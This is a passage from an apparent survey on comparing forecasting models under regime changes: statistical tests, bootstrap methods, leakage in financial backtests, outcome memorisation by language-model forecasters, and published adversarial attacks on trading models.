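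RevIN makes the forecast rise by 10 whenever every reading in the window rises by 10. This is correct when the level has really changed, but a false change shifts the forecast by the same amount. Adversarial training can't remove this response, which comes from the normalization rather than the weights.

Early evidence on adversarial training was mixed even for image classification, which should be an easier case because a slightly altered photo of a dog still shows a dog. In tests by Taori and colleagues on small changes between video frames, adversarially trained classifiers did better than their clean accuracy predicted, but worse than the same models without adversarial training.

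The studies discussed so far don't show whether adversarial training helps time-series forecasters handle shift. None of the forecasting studies in this section trains models against attacks, and the forecasting defences described earlier were scored on clean and attacked data, without a separate test for shift. A direct test would train one forecaster normally, another with random noise, and a third against attacks, all with the same architecture, and compare them under two kinds of shift. In one, a sensor drifts but the outcomes stay the same. In the other, the level really changes and the outcomes move with the inputs. By the argument above, adversarial training should help with the drifting sensor and could do harm when the level changes.

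## Testing a difference when the ranking changes over time

Two models almost never have the same average error, so one will look better even if they are equally good. With time series, it is harder to tell whether the gap is due to chance because errors on neighbouring days are similar and the better model can change with the regime.

Take 500 days of one-day-ahead forecasts by models A and B. Let $d_t$ be B's loss minus A's loss on day $t$, so a positive value favours A. On the 400 calm days, A is better by 0.05 on average. On the 100 crisis days, which fall into two separate crises of 50 days each, A is worse by 0.10. The overall average is

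$$\bar d=\frac{400(0.05)-100(0.10)}{500}=0.02$$

If $d_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the days are independent, this average has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{500}=0.0134$. The t-value is 1.49, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

But the differences on different days are usually not independent. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive autocorrelation in such differences as typical of macroeconomic studies. If the correlation is 0.6 between consecutive days and fades geometrically as the days get further apart, the variance of the average is $(1+0.6)/(1-0.6)=4$ times as large as it would be if the differences were independent. The standard error doubles to 0.027 and the t-value halves to 0.75.

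The average also does not show that the ranking reverses in crises. If the days were independent, A would be clearly better in calm periods (t = 3.4) and B in crises (t = −3.4). The overall winner depends on how common crises are. The models would tie if a third of the days were crisis days, and B would win if more were.

### The average difference

Diebold and Mariano published the standard test of an average difference in 1995. For $n$ forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, with $\hat\gamma_k$ as the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart, a common version of their statistic is

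$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/n}}$$

The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of ideal forecasts depend on each other only up to $h-1$ steps apart, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes. Real forecasts are rarely ideal. In the example $h=1$, so the sum is empty and the statistic is 1.49, although the correlation of 0.6 makes 0.75 the right value. A tester should therefore include more lags, usually with weights that shrink as the lag grows.

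With few forecasts, the test tends to be unreliable. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses a standard correction that multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t distribution. For 60 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is 0.81, so a statistic of 2.2 shrinks to 1.8 and is no longer significant. For the 500 one-day forecasts, the correction makes almost no difference.

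The test assumes that $d_t$ has a constant mean, a constant and finite variance, and correlations between days that depend only on how far apart the days are. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, notes that this assumption applies to the differences, not the errors. If a crisis raises both models' losses by the same amount, the increase cancels in the difference. In the example it doesn't cancel, and the mean of $d_t$ moves from 0.05 to −0.10 and back. Diebold adds that the assumption may still hold if such breaks recur in a stable pattern. The test then concerns the average over calm and crisis days in their long-run proportions, and a period with only two crises is weak evidence of those proportions.

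A reversal also makes the average difference harder to detect. Because crisis days come in clusters, the change in mean appears as autocorrelation in a variance estimate that uses 20 lags with declining weights. Even if the remaining noise were independent, this would raise the estimated variance by about two-thirds and lower the t-value from 1.49 to about 1.2.

### Predicting the better model

A user who can switch models needs to know whether current conditions predict which forecast will be better tomorrow. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the hypothesis that they don't:

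$$\mathbb{E}[d_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=0$$

where $\mathcal F_t$ is everything known on day $t$. The tester puts a few conditions into a vector $q_t$, multiplies it by the next day's difference to get $z_{t+1}=q_t d_{t+1}$, and computes

$$T=n\,\bar z^{\top}\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar z,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_t z_{t+1}z_{t+1}^{\top}$$

If the hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are conditions. In the example, the two conditions are a constant and a crisis indicator, and $T$ is 21.6, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99.

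This formula ignores autocorrelation because the hypothesis rules it out for one-day forecasts. If the differences are correlated, today's difference helps to predict tomorrow's, so the hypothesis is false whether or not crises matter. To test the effect of crises, the tester has to allow for the correlation, which reduces $T$ to about 5.4, just below the limit. Diebold suggests regressing $d_t$ on a constant and a business-cycle indicator, with standard errors that allow for dependence. If a crisis indicator is used instead, the regression tests only whether the difference changes between regimes, and the t-value of −2.3 is significant. The 5% level no longer holds if the tester chooses between the two tests after seeing both results.

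As with the traffic regimes, the crisis indicator must use only information available when the forecast is made. Otherwise, a model that always predicts a crash could look excellent on crisis days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* warns against selecting test cases by extreme outcomes for this reason. Volatility over the previous 20 days would be a valid indicator, although it flags a crisis late.

Giacomini and White also use the test to choose a model for the next forecast. They regress past differences in loss on the conditions and pick the model with the lower predicted loss. In the example, using A in calm periods and B in crises lowers the average loss by 0.02 compared with always using A. If the indicator switches ten days late at the start and end of each crisis, the reduction falls to 0.014.

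Their test compares complete forecasting methods, including how much history each model trains on. It requires a training window of limited length, so it doesn't cover models that retrain on all past data, such as the full-history versions in Song and Ding's return comparison.

### Following the difference through time

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which condition matters. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, propose a fluctuation test, which computes the average difference in a rolling window of $m$ days and scales it by an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the long-run standard deviation:

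$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1}d_j$$

The tester plots $F_t$ and compares its largest absolute value with a critical value. The critical value has to be higher than 1.96, because the largest of many values will often exceed 1.96 by chance.

*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) applies the fluctuation test to forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar since 1973. A model based on interest-rate differences has a mean squared error of 0.0249, and a random walk, which predicts no change, has 0.0245. Tests of the average error show no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

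The same cancellation can hide bias in a single series of forecasts. Rossi reports that the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high in later decades. A standard test for bias over the whole period gives a p-value of 0.81, but a rolling version of the test rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

Testing a model's coefficients for breaks is a poor substitute for testing its losses. Suppose the outcome is $\beta x$ plus noise and a model always predicts zero. If $\beta$ doubles while the standard deviation of $x$ halves, the model's mean squared error stays the same even though the relation has changed. Rossi concludes that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance.

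The fluctuation test would probably miss the reversal between A and B. A 100-day window centred on a crisis also contains 50 calm days, so $F_t$ averages only −0.8. A 50-day window gives −2.4, and this is the shortest window Krueger's software for the test allows (a tenth of the test period). Even with ten non-overlapping windows, the critical value would have to be 2.8 to keep false alarms at 5%, and overlapping windows raise it further.

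*Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) instead applies standard tests for structural change to the mean of $d_t$. Martins and Perron argue that the fluctuation test can lose power once it allows for autocorrelation. Giacomini and Rossi have a second test for a single lasting switch, which tries every possible switch date. This test suits a permanent change in market rules better than two short crises.

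The table summarises the three main tests. The fluctuation row shows the size of $F_t$ in a 50-day window that covers one crisis.

| Test | Hypothesis it tests | Independent days | Variance of the mean four times as large | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | The average difference is zero | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.96 |
| Giacomini–White | Known conditions don't predict the difference | 21.6 | 5.4 | 5.99 |
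| Fluctuation | The local average difference is always zero | 2.4 | 1.2 | Above 2.8 |

### The best of many models

Suppose a developer tries 100 variants of a model and reports the best one. If none has any skill relative to the benchmark and their results are independent, each t-value is roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ as its density and cumulative distribution, the expected maximum is

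$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\cdot100\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx\approx2.5$$

On average, the best of the 100 useless variants will therefore look 2.5 standard errors better than the benchmark. With the example's standard error of 0.027, that is an apparent gain of 0.067, more than three times A's lead over B. The probability that at least one of the 100 passes a one-sided 5% test is 99.4%. Keeping the chance of any false success at 5% would require a t-value threshold of about 3.3.

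The t-values for variants of one model are usually correlated, which reduces the problem. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the expected maximum falls to about 1.1 and the 5% limit to about 2.6. A good correction should take this into account, since requiring a t-value of 3.3 regardless would reject real improvements.

White's reality check, from 2000, does this by resampling. Corradi and Swanson (2012), in *A Survey of Recent Advances in Forecast Accuracy Comparison Testing*, review it among the methods for comparing many models. It works as follows:

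1. Compute each model's average gain over the benchmark, $\bar d_k$, and record the largest.
2. Resample the test days, using the same days for every model, and recompute each average gain, $\bar d_k^*$.
3. Subtract the original gain from each, so that no model has a real advantage, and record the largest $\bar d_k^*-\bar d_k$.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the original one.

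A poor model with erratic results can keep this test from detecting another model's real gain. If the poor model's average gain is −1 with a standard error of 0.5, step 3 removes the −1 but keeps the noise. That noise alone pushes the maximum above 0.8 in at least 5% of the resamples, so a real gain of 0.1 by another model can't be significant. Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability divides each gain by its standard error and limits the influence of clearly poor models.

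Both tests need a benchmark model, but the model confidence set (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) doesn't. It starts with all the models, tests whether they are equally accurate, removes the worst if they aren't, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. At the 95% level, the remaining set should contain the best model in about 95% of applications. A large set doesn't prove that its members are equally good, because short or noisy data also leave many models in it.

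*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the Diebold–Mariano test to compare two models and the model confidence set to compare more than two. It also counts how often a test rejects equality in favour of the wrong model, an error that readers can't detect from reported significance alone.

In their usual form, all three methods for many models compare averages over the whole test period, so they can miss a reversal, as the Diebold–Mariano test can. Running them separately for each regime helps, but every extra regime, loss function or training window adds more combinations to search. With 100 models, three losses and four definitions of a crisis, there are 1,200 combinations. If they were independent and none had a real advantage, the best would still be expected to show an apparent advantage of 3.3 standard errors. The correction for this search works only if it includes the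 combinations that the developer tried and discarded. Rossi notes that data snooping can also produce apparent instability, because a relation found by luck tends to disappear in later data.

### Resampling blocks of days

Block resampling draws runs of consecutive days with replacement, which preserves the dependence between days within each run. Resampling single days would destroy it. For the 500 days, a tester could draw 25 blocks of 20 days, join them, compute the average difference, and repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error.

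The blocks must be much longer than the span of the dependence. If the correlation starts at 0.6 and decays geometrically, the expected results are roughly as follows.

| Block length | Standard error | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.013 | 1.49 |
| 5 days | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| 20 days | 0.026 | 0.78 |
| Correct value | 0.027 | 0.75 |

Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from, which makes the estimate noisier. Trying several block lengths shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

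### Two crises are two observations

Block resampling can't make up for having too few crises in the data. Suppose A trails B by 0.11 in the first crisis and by 0.09 in the second. Resampling whole crises gives only three possible averages, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, so B comes out ahead in every resample, however different a third crisis might be.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If it concerns only these two crises, all 100 days are relevant. If it concerns crises in general, the difference between one crisis and the next matters too. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the models' true difference from crisis to crisis, $K$ the number of crises, $\sigma$ the daily standard deviation within a crisis and $n_c$ the number of crisis days. If the days within a crisis are otherwise independent,

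$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d_{\text{crisis}})=\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_c}$$

With $\tau=0.15$ and $\sigma=0.29$, two crises of 50 days each give a standard error of 0.110. Lengthening each crisis to 500 days only reduces it to 0.106. Twenty crises of five days each, which also total 100 days, give 0.044.

*ForeComp* (2026), a software package for comparing forecasts, includes a test that splits the data into $q$ blocks and uses a t distribution with $q-1$ degrees of freedom. Applied to the two crisis averages, this approach gives a mean of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.01, so the t-value is −10. With one degree of freedom, the 5% limit is 12.7, so the difference isn't significant even though the two averages agree closely. Counting wins leads to a similar conclusion. If A and B were equally likely to win each crise, the same one would win both crises half the time, but would win all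 of six crises only 3% of the time.

### An order of analysis

1. Define the regimes from information available when each forecast is made, and count the separate episodes of each.
2. Choose the loss, the benchmark and one main comparison, such as A against B in crises.
3. Choose the test, the number of lags and the block length, and list every model and setting in the search.
4. Run the forecasts, plot $d_t$ over time and apply the chosen test.
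5. Report the difference in each regime with its uncertainty and number of episodes, and correct for every variant tried.

If the plot reveals an unexpected reversal, the tester can report it, but needs later data to test it.

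## Financial regime changes as a stress test

Every step of that procedure is harder with daily market returns, mostly because the signal is so weak. A model that explains 0.1% of their variance can be useful, but the t-value of such a signal after $n$ days is only about $\sqrt{0.001\,n}$, so it takes about 15 years of data to reach 1.96.

Markets also offer few regimes to learn from. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models a market that switches at random between calm and crisis, and cuts its history into blocks long enough to be nearly independent. The block length is

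$$\frac{\ln(nC)}{g}$$

where $g$ is the sum of the daily probabilities of entering and leaving a crisis, and $C$ is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime. Suppose calm spells last 200 days on average and crises 50. In 25 years of daily data, about 6,300 days, each block has to be 415 days long, and only 15 fit. The calculation is deliberately cautious, but a researcher with 6,300 returns clearly has far fewer than 6,300 independent observations of how regimes behave.

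A central bank can also change the rules of a market without warning. From 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, but it dropped the limit on 15 January 2015. The euro lost nearly a fifth of its value against the franc that day, and the calm prices of the previous three years gave a model trained on them no basis for predicting the fall.

Finally, a forecast can change the price it predicts, because traders react to it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Portfolios built on them earned 26% less after the original studies' data ended, and 58% less after publication.

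### Dating regimes without hindsight

A test across regimes needs a rule for deciding which regime each day belongs to. Hamilton's 1989 paper on the business cycle introduced the standard model, in which a hidden state switches between regimes with fixed probabilities. Let $a$ be the daily probability of moving from calm to crisis and $b$ that of moving back. If $p_{t-1}$ is yesterday's probability of a crisis, today's probability before and after the return $r_t$ arrives is

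$$q_t=(1-b)\,p_{t-1}+a\,(1-p_{t-1}),\qquad p_t=\frac{q_t\,\phi_1(r_t)}{q_t\,\phi_1(r_t)+(1-q_t)\,\phi_0(r_t)}$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$ are the densities of returns in a crisis and in calm. This is the filtered probability, and it uses only past data. The smoothed probability uses the whole sample up to the last day $T$. It works backwards and revises each day in the light of what followed:

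$$p_{t|T}=p_t\left[(1-b)\,\frac{p_{t+1|T}}{q_{t+1}}+b\,\frac{1-p_{t+1|T}}{1-q_{t+1}}\right]$$

Take $a=0.01$, $b=0.05$, a standard deviation of 1% in calm and 3% in a crisis, and a starting crisis probability of 2%.

| Day | Return | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5% | 14% | 79% |
| 2 | +0.5% | 6% | 84% |
| 3 | −3.0% | 55% | 99% |
| 4 | +2.5% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 5 | −3.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

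A backtest that holds shares only when the smoothed probability is below 50% skips all five days and avoids a loss of 6%. A trader who follows the filtered probability gets the signal on the evening of day 3, after losing 5%. The backtest avoids the fall on day 1 because the smoothed probability for that day is calculated using the later falls on days 3 and 5.

Filtered probabilities can also leak future information. Software often estimates $a$, $b$ and the two standard deviations from the whole sample before running the filter, so even the earliest probabilities depend on later crises. To avoid this, the tester has to re-estimate these values as the test moves forward. Official recession dates can leak too, because they are announced late. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

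Detecting a crisis is easier than predicting how common crises will be. Poudel calculates the change in a forecaster's error by weighting its past errors on calm and crisis days by the new share of each. On 25 years of equity index data, a penalty computed from the actual later share of crisis days had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in error. The version computed from training data alone had no significant correlation. The calculation also assumes that the next crisis will resemble the last one, which is doubtful in markets.

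### A walk-forward test for daily returns

1. After the close on day $t$, prepare the model using only data published by then. This includes the scaling, the regime probabilities and the choice of settings.
2. Forecast the return from the next morning's opening price to the opening price a day later. Nobody can trade at a closing price that the model needs as an input.
3. Record two baseline forecasts, zero and the average of all returns so far.
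4. Turn the forecast into a position and subtract the cost of trading.
5. Move forward one day. Refit on a fixed schedule, and never revise an earlier forecast.

The hardest part is using only data "published by then". Statistical agencies revise their figures, and share databases may leave out companies that later failed. FRED, a widely used database of US economic data, lists first-quarter GDP under 1 January, although the first estimate normally appears in late April.

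The out-of-sample $R^2$ is the skill score computed from squared errors, and its baseline forecast is either zero or the historical mean up to the day before. The choice of baseline matters when signals are this weak. If returns average 0.04% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, a constant forecast of 0.04% has an $R^2$ of 0.16% against zero, so a model could reach that score by learning only that shares tend to rise.

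When a model forecasts returns for many stocks, the tester can rank the stocks each day by forecast and by actual return, then average the daily correlations between the two rankings. This measure ignores moves of the whole market, so it suits a trader who buys the stocks with the highest forecasts and sells those with the lowest. It also gives a tiny company whose shares are very hard to trade the same weight as a large one.

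The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying a daily ratio by $\sqrt{252}$ makes it annual. If forecasts are well calibrated, positions are proportional to them, and returns are roughly normal, then before costs

$$\text{annual Sharpe ratio}\approx\sqrt{252}\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1+R^2}}$$

A daily $R^2$ of 0.25% corresponds to an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, and one of 1% to about 1.6, so a much higher $R^2$ on a heavily traded market is a reason to check for data leakage. Song and Ding's daily $R^2$ of about 0.35 (35%), for instance, came from using inputs from the same day as the target.

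The annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. Over five years, that is about 0.45, so the best of 100 independent useless strategies will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. The ratio, like an average error, must therefore be corrected for the number of variants tried.

### A positive R² that loses money

Suppose a model forecasts a share's daily return as either +0.05% or −0.05%, the forecasts are correct on average, and returns have a standard deviation of 1%. The model's $R^2$ against a forecast of zero is $0.05^2/1^2=0.25\%$. A trader who holds the share after a positive forecast and bets against it after a negative one earns an average of 0.05% a day before costs. Each time the forecast changes sign, the trader must trade twice the capital, and trading costs 0.06% of the amount traded.

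| | Sign changes every second day on average | Sign changes every tenth day on average |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Daily return before costs | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| Traded per day, as a multiple of capital | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Daily cost | 0.060% | 0.012% |
| Daily return after costs | −0.010% | 0.038% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio after costs | −0.16 | 0.60 |

The two signals are equally accurate, but only the slower one makes money. $R^2$ can also mislead in the other direction. Multiplying all the model's forecasts by ten would lower its $R^2$ to −20% without changing its trades.

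### From the historical mean to foundation models

*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2008) tested variables that earlier researchers had recommended for predicting the US stock market's return above the risk-free rate, such as dividend yields and interest-rate spreads. Most of them had predicted poorly for 30 years, and an investor using only the information available at the time couldn't have profited from them. Much of the apparent success of several variables came from a single episode, the oil shock of 1973–1975.

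Campbell and Thompson (2008) replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* that many of these regressions do beat the historical mean under mild restrictions. They required each coefficient to have the sign that theory predicts, and replaced negative forecasts with zero. The remaining $R^2$ was small, but they argued that it should be compared with the square of the market's own Sharpe ratio $S$. For an investor who trades off mean against variance, the forecasts multiply the average return by

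$$\frac{S^2+R^2}{(1-R^2)\,S^2}$$

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 gives a monthly $S^2$ of 0.0133, so a monthly $R^2$ of 0.5% raises the average return by 38%. The investor also takes more risk to earn that return, and the formula leaves out trading costs. The reply shows that a small $R^2$ can matter, but not that any particular variable will keep predicting returns. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov later examined 29 newer variables with data to 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample.

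Simple baselines still outperform some deep learning models in finance. In *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) compared 16 deep learning architectures, trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio directly, on 15 years of daily futures prices for commodities, currencies, bonds and share indices. Several well-known designs, including generic Transformers and state space models, did worse than AR(1), a linear model that uses only the latest value of each input. The highest Sharpe ratio came from an LSTM preceded by a small network that weights the inputs at each step. Linear models were sometimes competitive in volatile periods, but their performance was unstable over time.

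These main scores leave out trading costs, and the way the study sizes positions makes costs matter. It multiplies each model output, between −1 and 1, by

$$\frac{10\%}{\text{the asset's recent annual volatility}}$$

The position in a bond future with a volatility of 2% can therefore be five times the capital assigned to it, and a full reversal trades ten times that capital. For a share index with a volatility of 20%, the same reversal trades an amount equal to the capital. In a separate analysis, the strategy using a different model, the xLSTM, could bear the most cost before its profit disappeared.

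Some of the spread in Sharpe ratios could also be due to chance. Even if all 15 years were test data, the standard error would be 0.26, and the best of 16 independent models with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 on average. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues average the positions of the ten training runs with the best validation loss, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having only one history of the market.

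*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) seems to favour different models. In 918 runs on cryptocurrencies, exchange rates and share indices, ModernTCN (a convolutional network) and PatchTST ranked highest in all three markets. But the study ranks models by forecast error, not by profit per unit of risk, and none of its nine architectures is a no-change forecast, so the ranking doesn't show whether any of them would be useful to a trader.

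*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) is the most direct test for time-series foundation models. On daily returns from markets around the world, models used as released did poorly against standard benchmarks, and fine-tuning didn't fix this. The same kinds of model did much better when pretrained from scratch on financial data. A likely reason is that general pretraining rewards models for finding seasonal patterns and trends, which daily returns barely have. The paper mainly compares markets rather than separate regimes, so it provides little evidence about how these models behave in a crash.

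*ARTEMIS* (Ray, 2026) includes a crash, with Chronos-2 among the baselines, but the crash is synthetic, so the simulation's designer decided how predictable it was. The new model predicted the direction correctly 65% of the time on the synthetic crash. On real order-book data, where the task was to predict volatility, its directional accuracy was 46%, below most baselines.

### A claim of robustness in crises

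*Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem, 2026) reports much better results on real crises. The paper forecasts the next day's returns of six exchange-traded funds, including an S&P 500 fund (SPY) and funds for oil, solar power and utilities. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each return from the previous day's returns of all six. The paper's hybrid model adapts the VAR to extreme returns and adds an LSTM that predicts the remaining error. Over 999 test days ending in November 2023, the hybrid's root mean squared error was about a third lower than the plain VAR's, and 42% lower during the COVID crisis.

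The size of this gain is the main reason for doubt. On SPY, the error fell from 0.0144 to 0.0093, so the $R^2$ relative to the VAR is

$$1-\left(\frac{0.0093}{0.0144}\right)^2=0.58$$

If the VAR is about as accurate as a zero forecast, as is usual for daily returns, the formula above gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9.6 before costs. If returns are normally distributed, the model would predict the direction correctly on 78% of days. An edge that large in one of the world's most heavily traded funds isn't credible without an independent replication.

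Gnandi and colleagues describe a strictly recursive test without future information, so any leak would be in the implementation details. A simple way to check is to replace the returns with independent random numbers and rerun the whole pipeline. Because these numbers are unpredictable, a pipeline without a leak should have an $R^2$ of about zero or slightly below. If the error still falls by a third, some information about the target day is reaching the model.

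The study has no zero or historical-mean baseline and no trading test. Two of its four lag-selection criteria chose no lags for the VAR, which reduces it to a constant forecast, the kind of baseline the study omits. The significance tests also contain a mistake, since the rows for two of the competing hybrids are identical for all six funds even though the two models' forecast errors differ.

The evidence on regimes is weaker than the summary suggests. Gnandi and colleagues label the regimes in hindsight, and the four periods add up to 1,180 days, so they overlap. The average gain during the energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine was 28.3%, the smallest of any period and below the 29.3% in normal times. This contradicts their statement that the gains were largest under stress, especially during COVID and the energy shock. Of those two crises, only COVID supports the statement, and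 that period covers just 104 days.

In *History Rhymes*, Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead find the five earlier days that most resemble the current day in news and economic conditions, and use the news from those days to help predict the next price move. They trained on the S&P 500 from 2007 to 2023 and tested on Apple and Exxon Mobil shares in 2024. According to the abstract, only this method had positive trading results, but the figures for Exxon contradict that.

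| Exxon Mobil, 2024 | Profit factor | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Market data only | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| News only | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| All inputs, no search for similar days | 0.89 | 2.65 |
| Search by news | 0.98 | 1.66 |
| Search by news and economic conditions | 1.16 | 0.61 |

The proposed method has the second-lowest Sharpe ratio, and using market data alone was also profitable. Three rows combine a positive Sharpe ratio with a profit factor below 1, which means an overall loss. This is impossible if both columns describe the same returns, because a strategy that loses money can't have a positive Sharpe ratio.

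On Apple, the news-only model predicted a rise almost every day, so it was effectively a buy-and-hold strategy. Its Sharpe ratio was −2.30, although Apple's share price rose by about 30% in 2024. One possible explanation is that the returns cover only the hours when the market was shut, since the target compares the next opening price with the previous close. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, so the proposed method's 0.95 on Apple could easily be luck. The test also ignores trading costs, changes the asset and the year together, and doesn't include a crisis.

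### Forecasters that may already know the outcome

A language model asked to forecast 2022 may have trained on articles from 2023. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't reliably help, so it can score well in a backtest by remembering outcomes instead of predicting them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, measured this with language models that search for evidence and then make financial forecasts. They compared events from before a model's training cutoff, settled events from after the cutoff, and live events whose outcomes were still unknown.

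In 25 of 27 comparisons across three models, three tasks and three markets, scores were higher before the cutoff than after it. The clearest case is predicting Chinese companies' unpublished results, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.9997 before the cutoff and 0.5655 after it. The score is roughly 1 minus the average relative error, and an average error of 0.03% looks like recall, since no analyst forecasts revenue that closely. Differences between the years could still explain part of the general gap. In a fourth task, predicting share prices, scores were higher after the cutoff in seven of nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues exclude this task from their count because it is sensitive to short-term price moves.

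Searching the web can leak outcomes even after the cutoff, because pages change after their displayed date. With unrestricted search, backtest scores differed from live scores by 0.120 on average. Rejecting pages by date cut the average difference to 0.062, and having another language model screen the content cut it to 0.029.

The table gives scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on US shares, with screening after the cutoff.

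| | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by future return | 0.685 | 0.514 | 0.427 |
| Direction after an event | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.679 |
| Company results | 0.953 | 0.864 | 0.829 |

Random rankings of 12 shares would average 0.417, so almost no ranking skill remains on live data. The direction scores are oddly high by comparison and deserve the same suspicion as an $R^2$ of 0.58. A forecaster who is right with probability $p$, and always reports that probability, scores $(2p-1)^2$, so a score of 0.679 requires being right 91% of the time.

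Liu and colleagues also reworded the questions without changing their meaning. This materially changed 17% to 24% of predictions, depending on the model and the software around it, while small changes to number formats and nonessential values changed 7% to 9%. The mean score moved by less than 0.003. The researchers take this stability as evidence that the models understand the tasks, but the mean would also be stable if the predictions changed at random, since as many would improve as get worse.

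For a trader who acts on single predictions, the changes in answers matter more than the mean. If rewording a question reverses a position, the trader pays transaction costs without having any new information. The study doesn't report how often the answers change when the same question is asked twice, so some of the 17% to 24% may be randomness in the models' output. Asking in several wordings and averaging the answers would reduce both sources of change.

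### Attacks on trading models

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) tested price-prediction models by altering the order book, the list of open offers to buy and sell. An attacker could do this by placing real orders, which requires capital and carries the risk that someone accepts them. The researchers limited the size of the orders to keep both the capital and the risk low, and could still make the models predict wrongly.

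In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya and colleagues altered price data before it reached the trading program. This attack ties up no capital but requires access to the data feed. They computed one small perturbation in advance and added it to later prices they hadn't seen. The perturbation fooled three trading algorithms, including ones whose parameters the attacker didn't know.

Public text is the easiest input to alter. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, added a single tweet, nearly identical in meaning to a real one, to the inputs of models that predict share prices from social media. This changed predictions often enough to cause substantial losses in simulated trading.

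All three studies use recorded or simulated markets, in which other traders don't respond to the false signal. They show that the models are vulnerable, but not that an attacker would make money. In a real market, false orders may be executed, other traders may bet against the distorted price, and placing orders intending to cancel them is illegal in the United States. The budget for such an attack is best stated in dollars and in the access it requires, because a limit in standard deviations is a poor guide to either.

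### What carries over to other fields

If a model beats the historical mean after trading costs, over several crises and with regimes dated from past data, its developers have shown that they can extract a weak signal without letting future data leak into the model. That skill is useful in any domain. The result is much weaker evidence that the model would forecast electricity demand well, because there the signal, such as last week's load, is strong and the difficulty lies in seasons, weather and new equipment.

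A model's failure in markets is equally weak evidence that it will fail elsewhere. A trading signal can vanish because other traders have found it, whereas households with heat pumps don't change their heating to defeat a forecaster. Markets most closely resemble fields with adaptive opponents, such as fraud detection, where criminals change their behaviour once a model starts to catch them.
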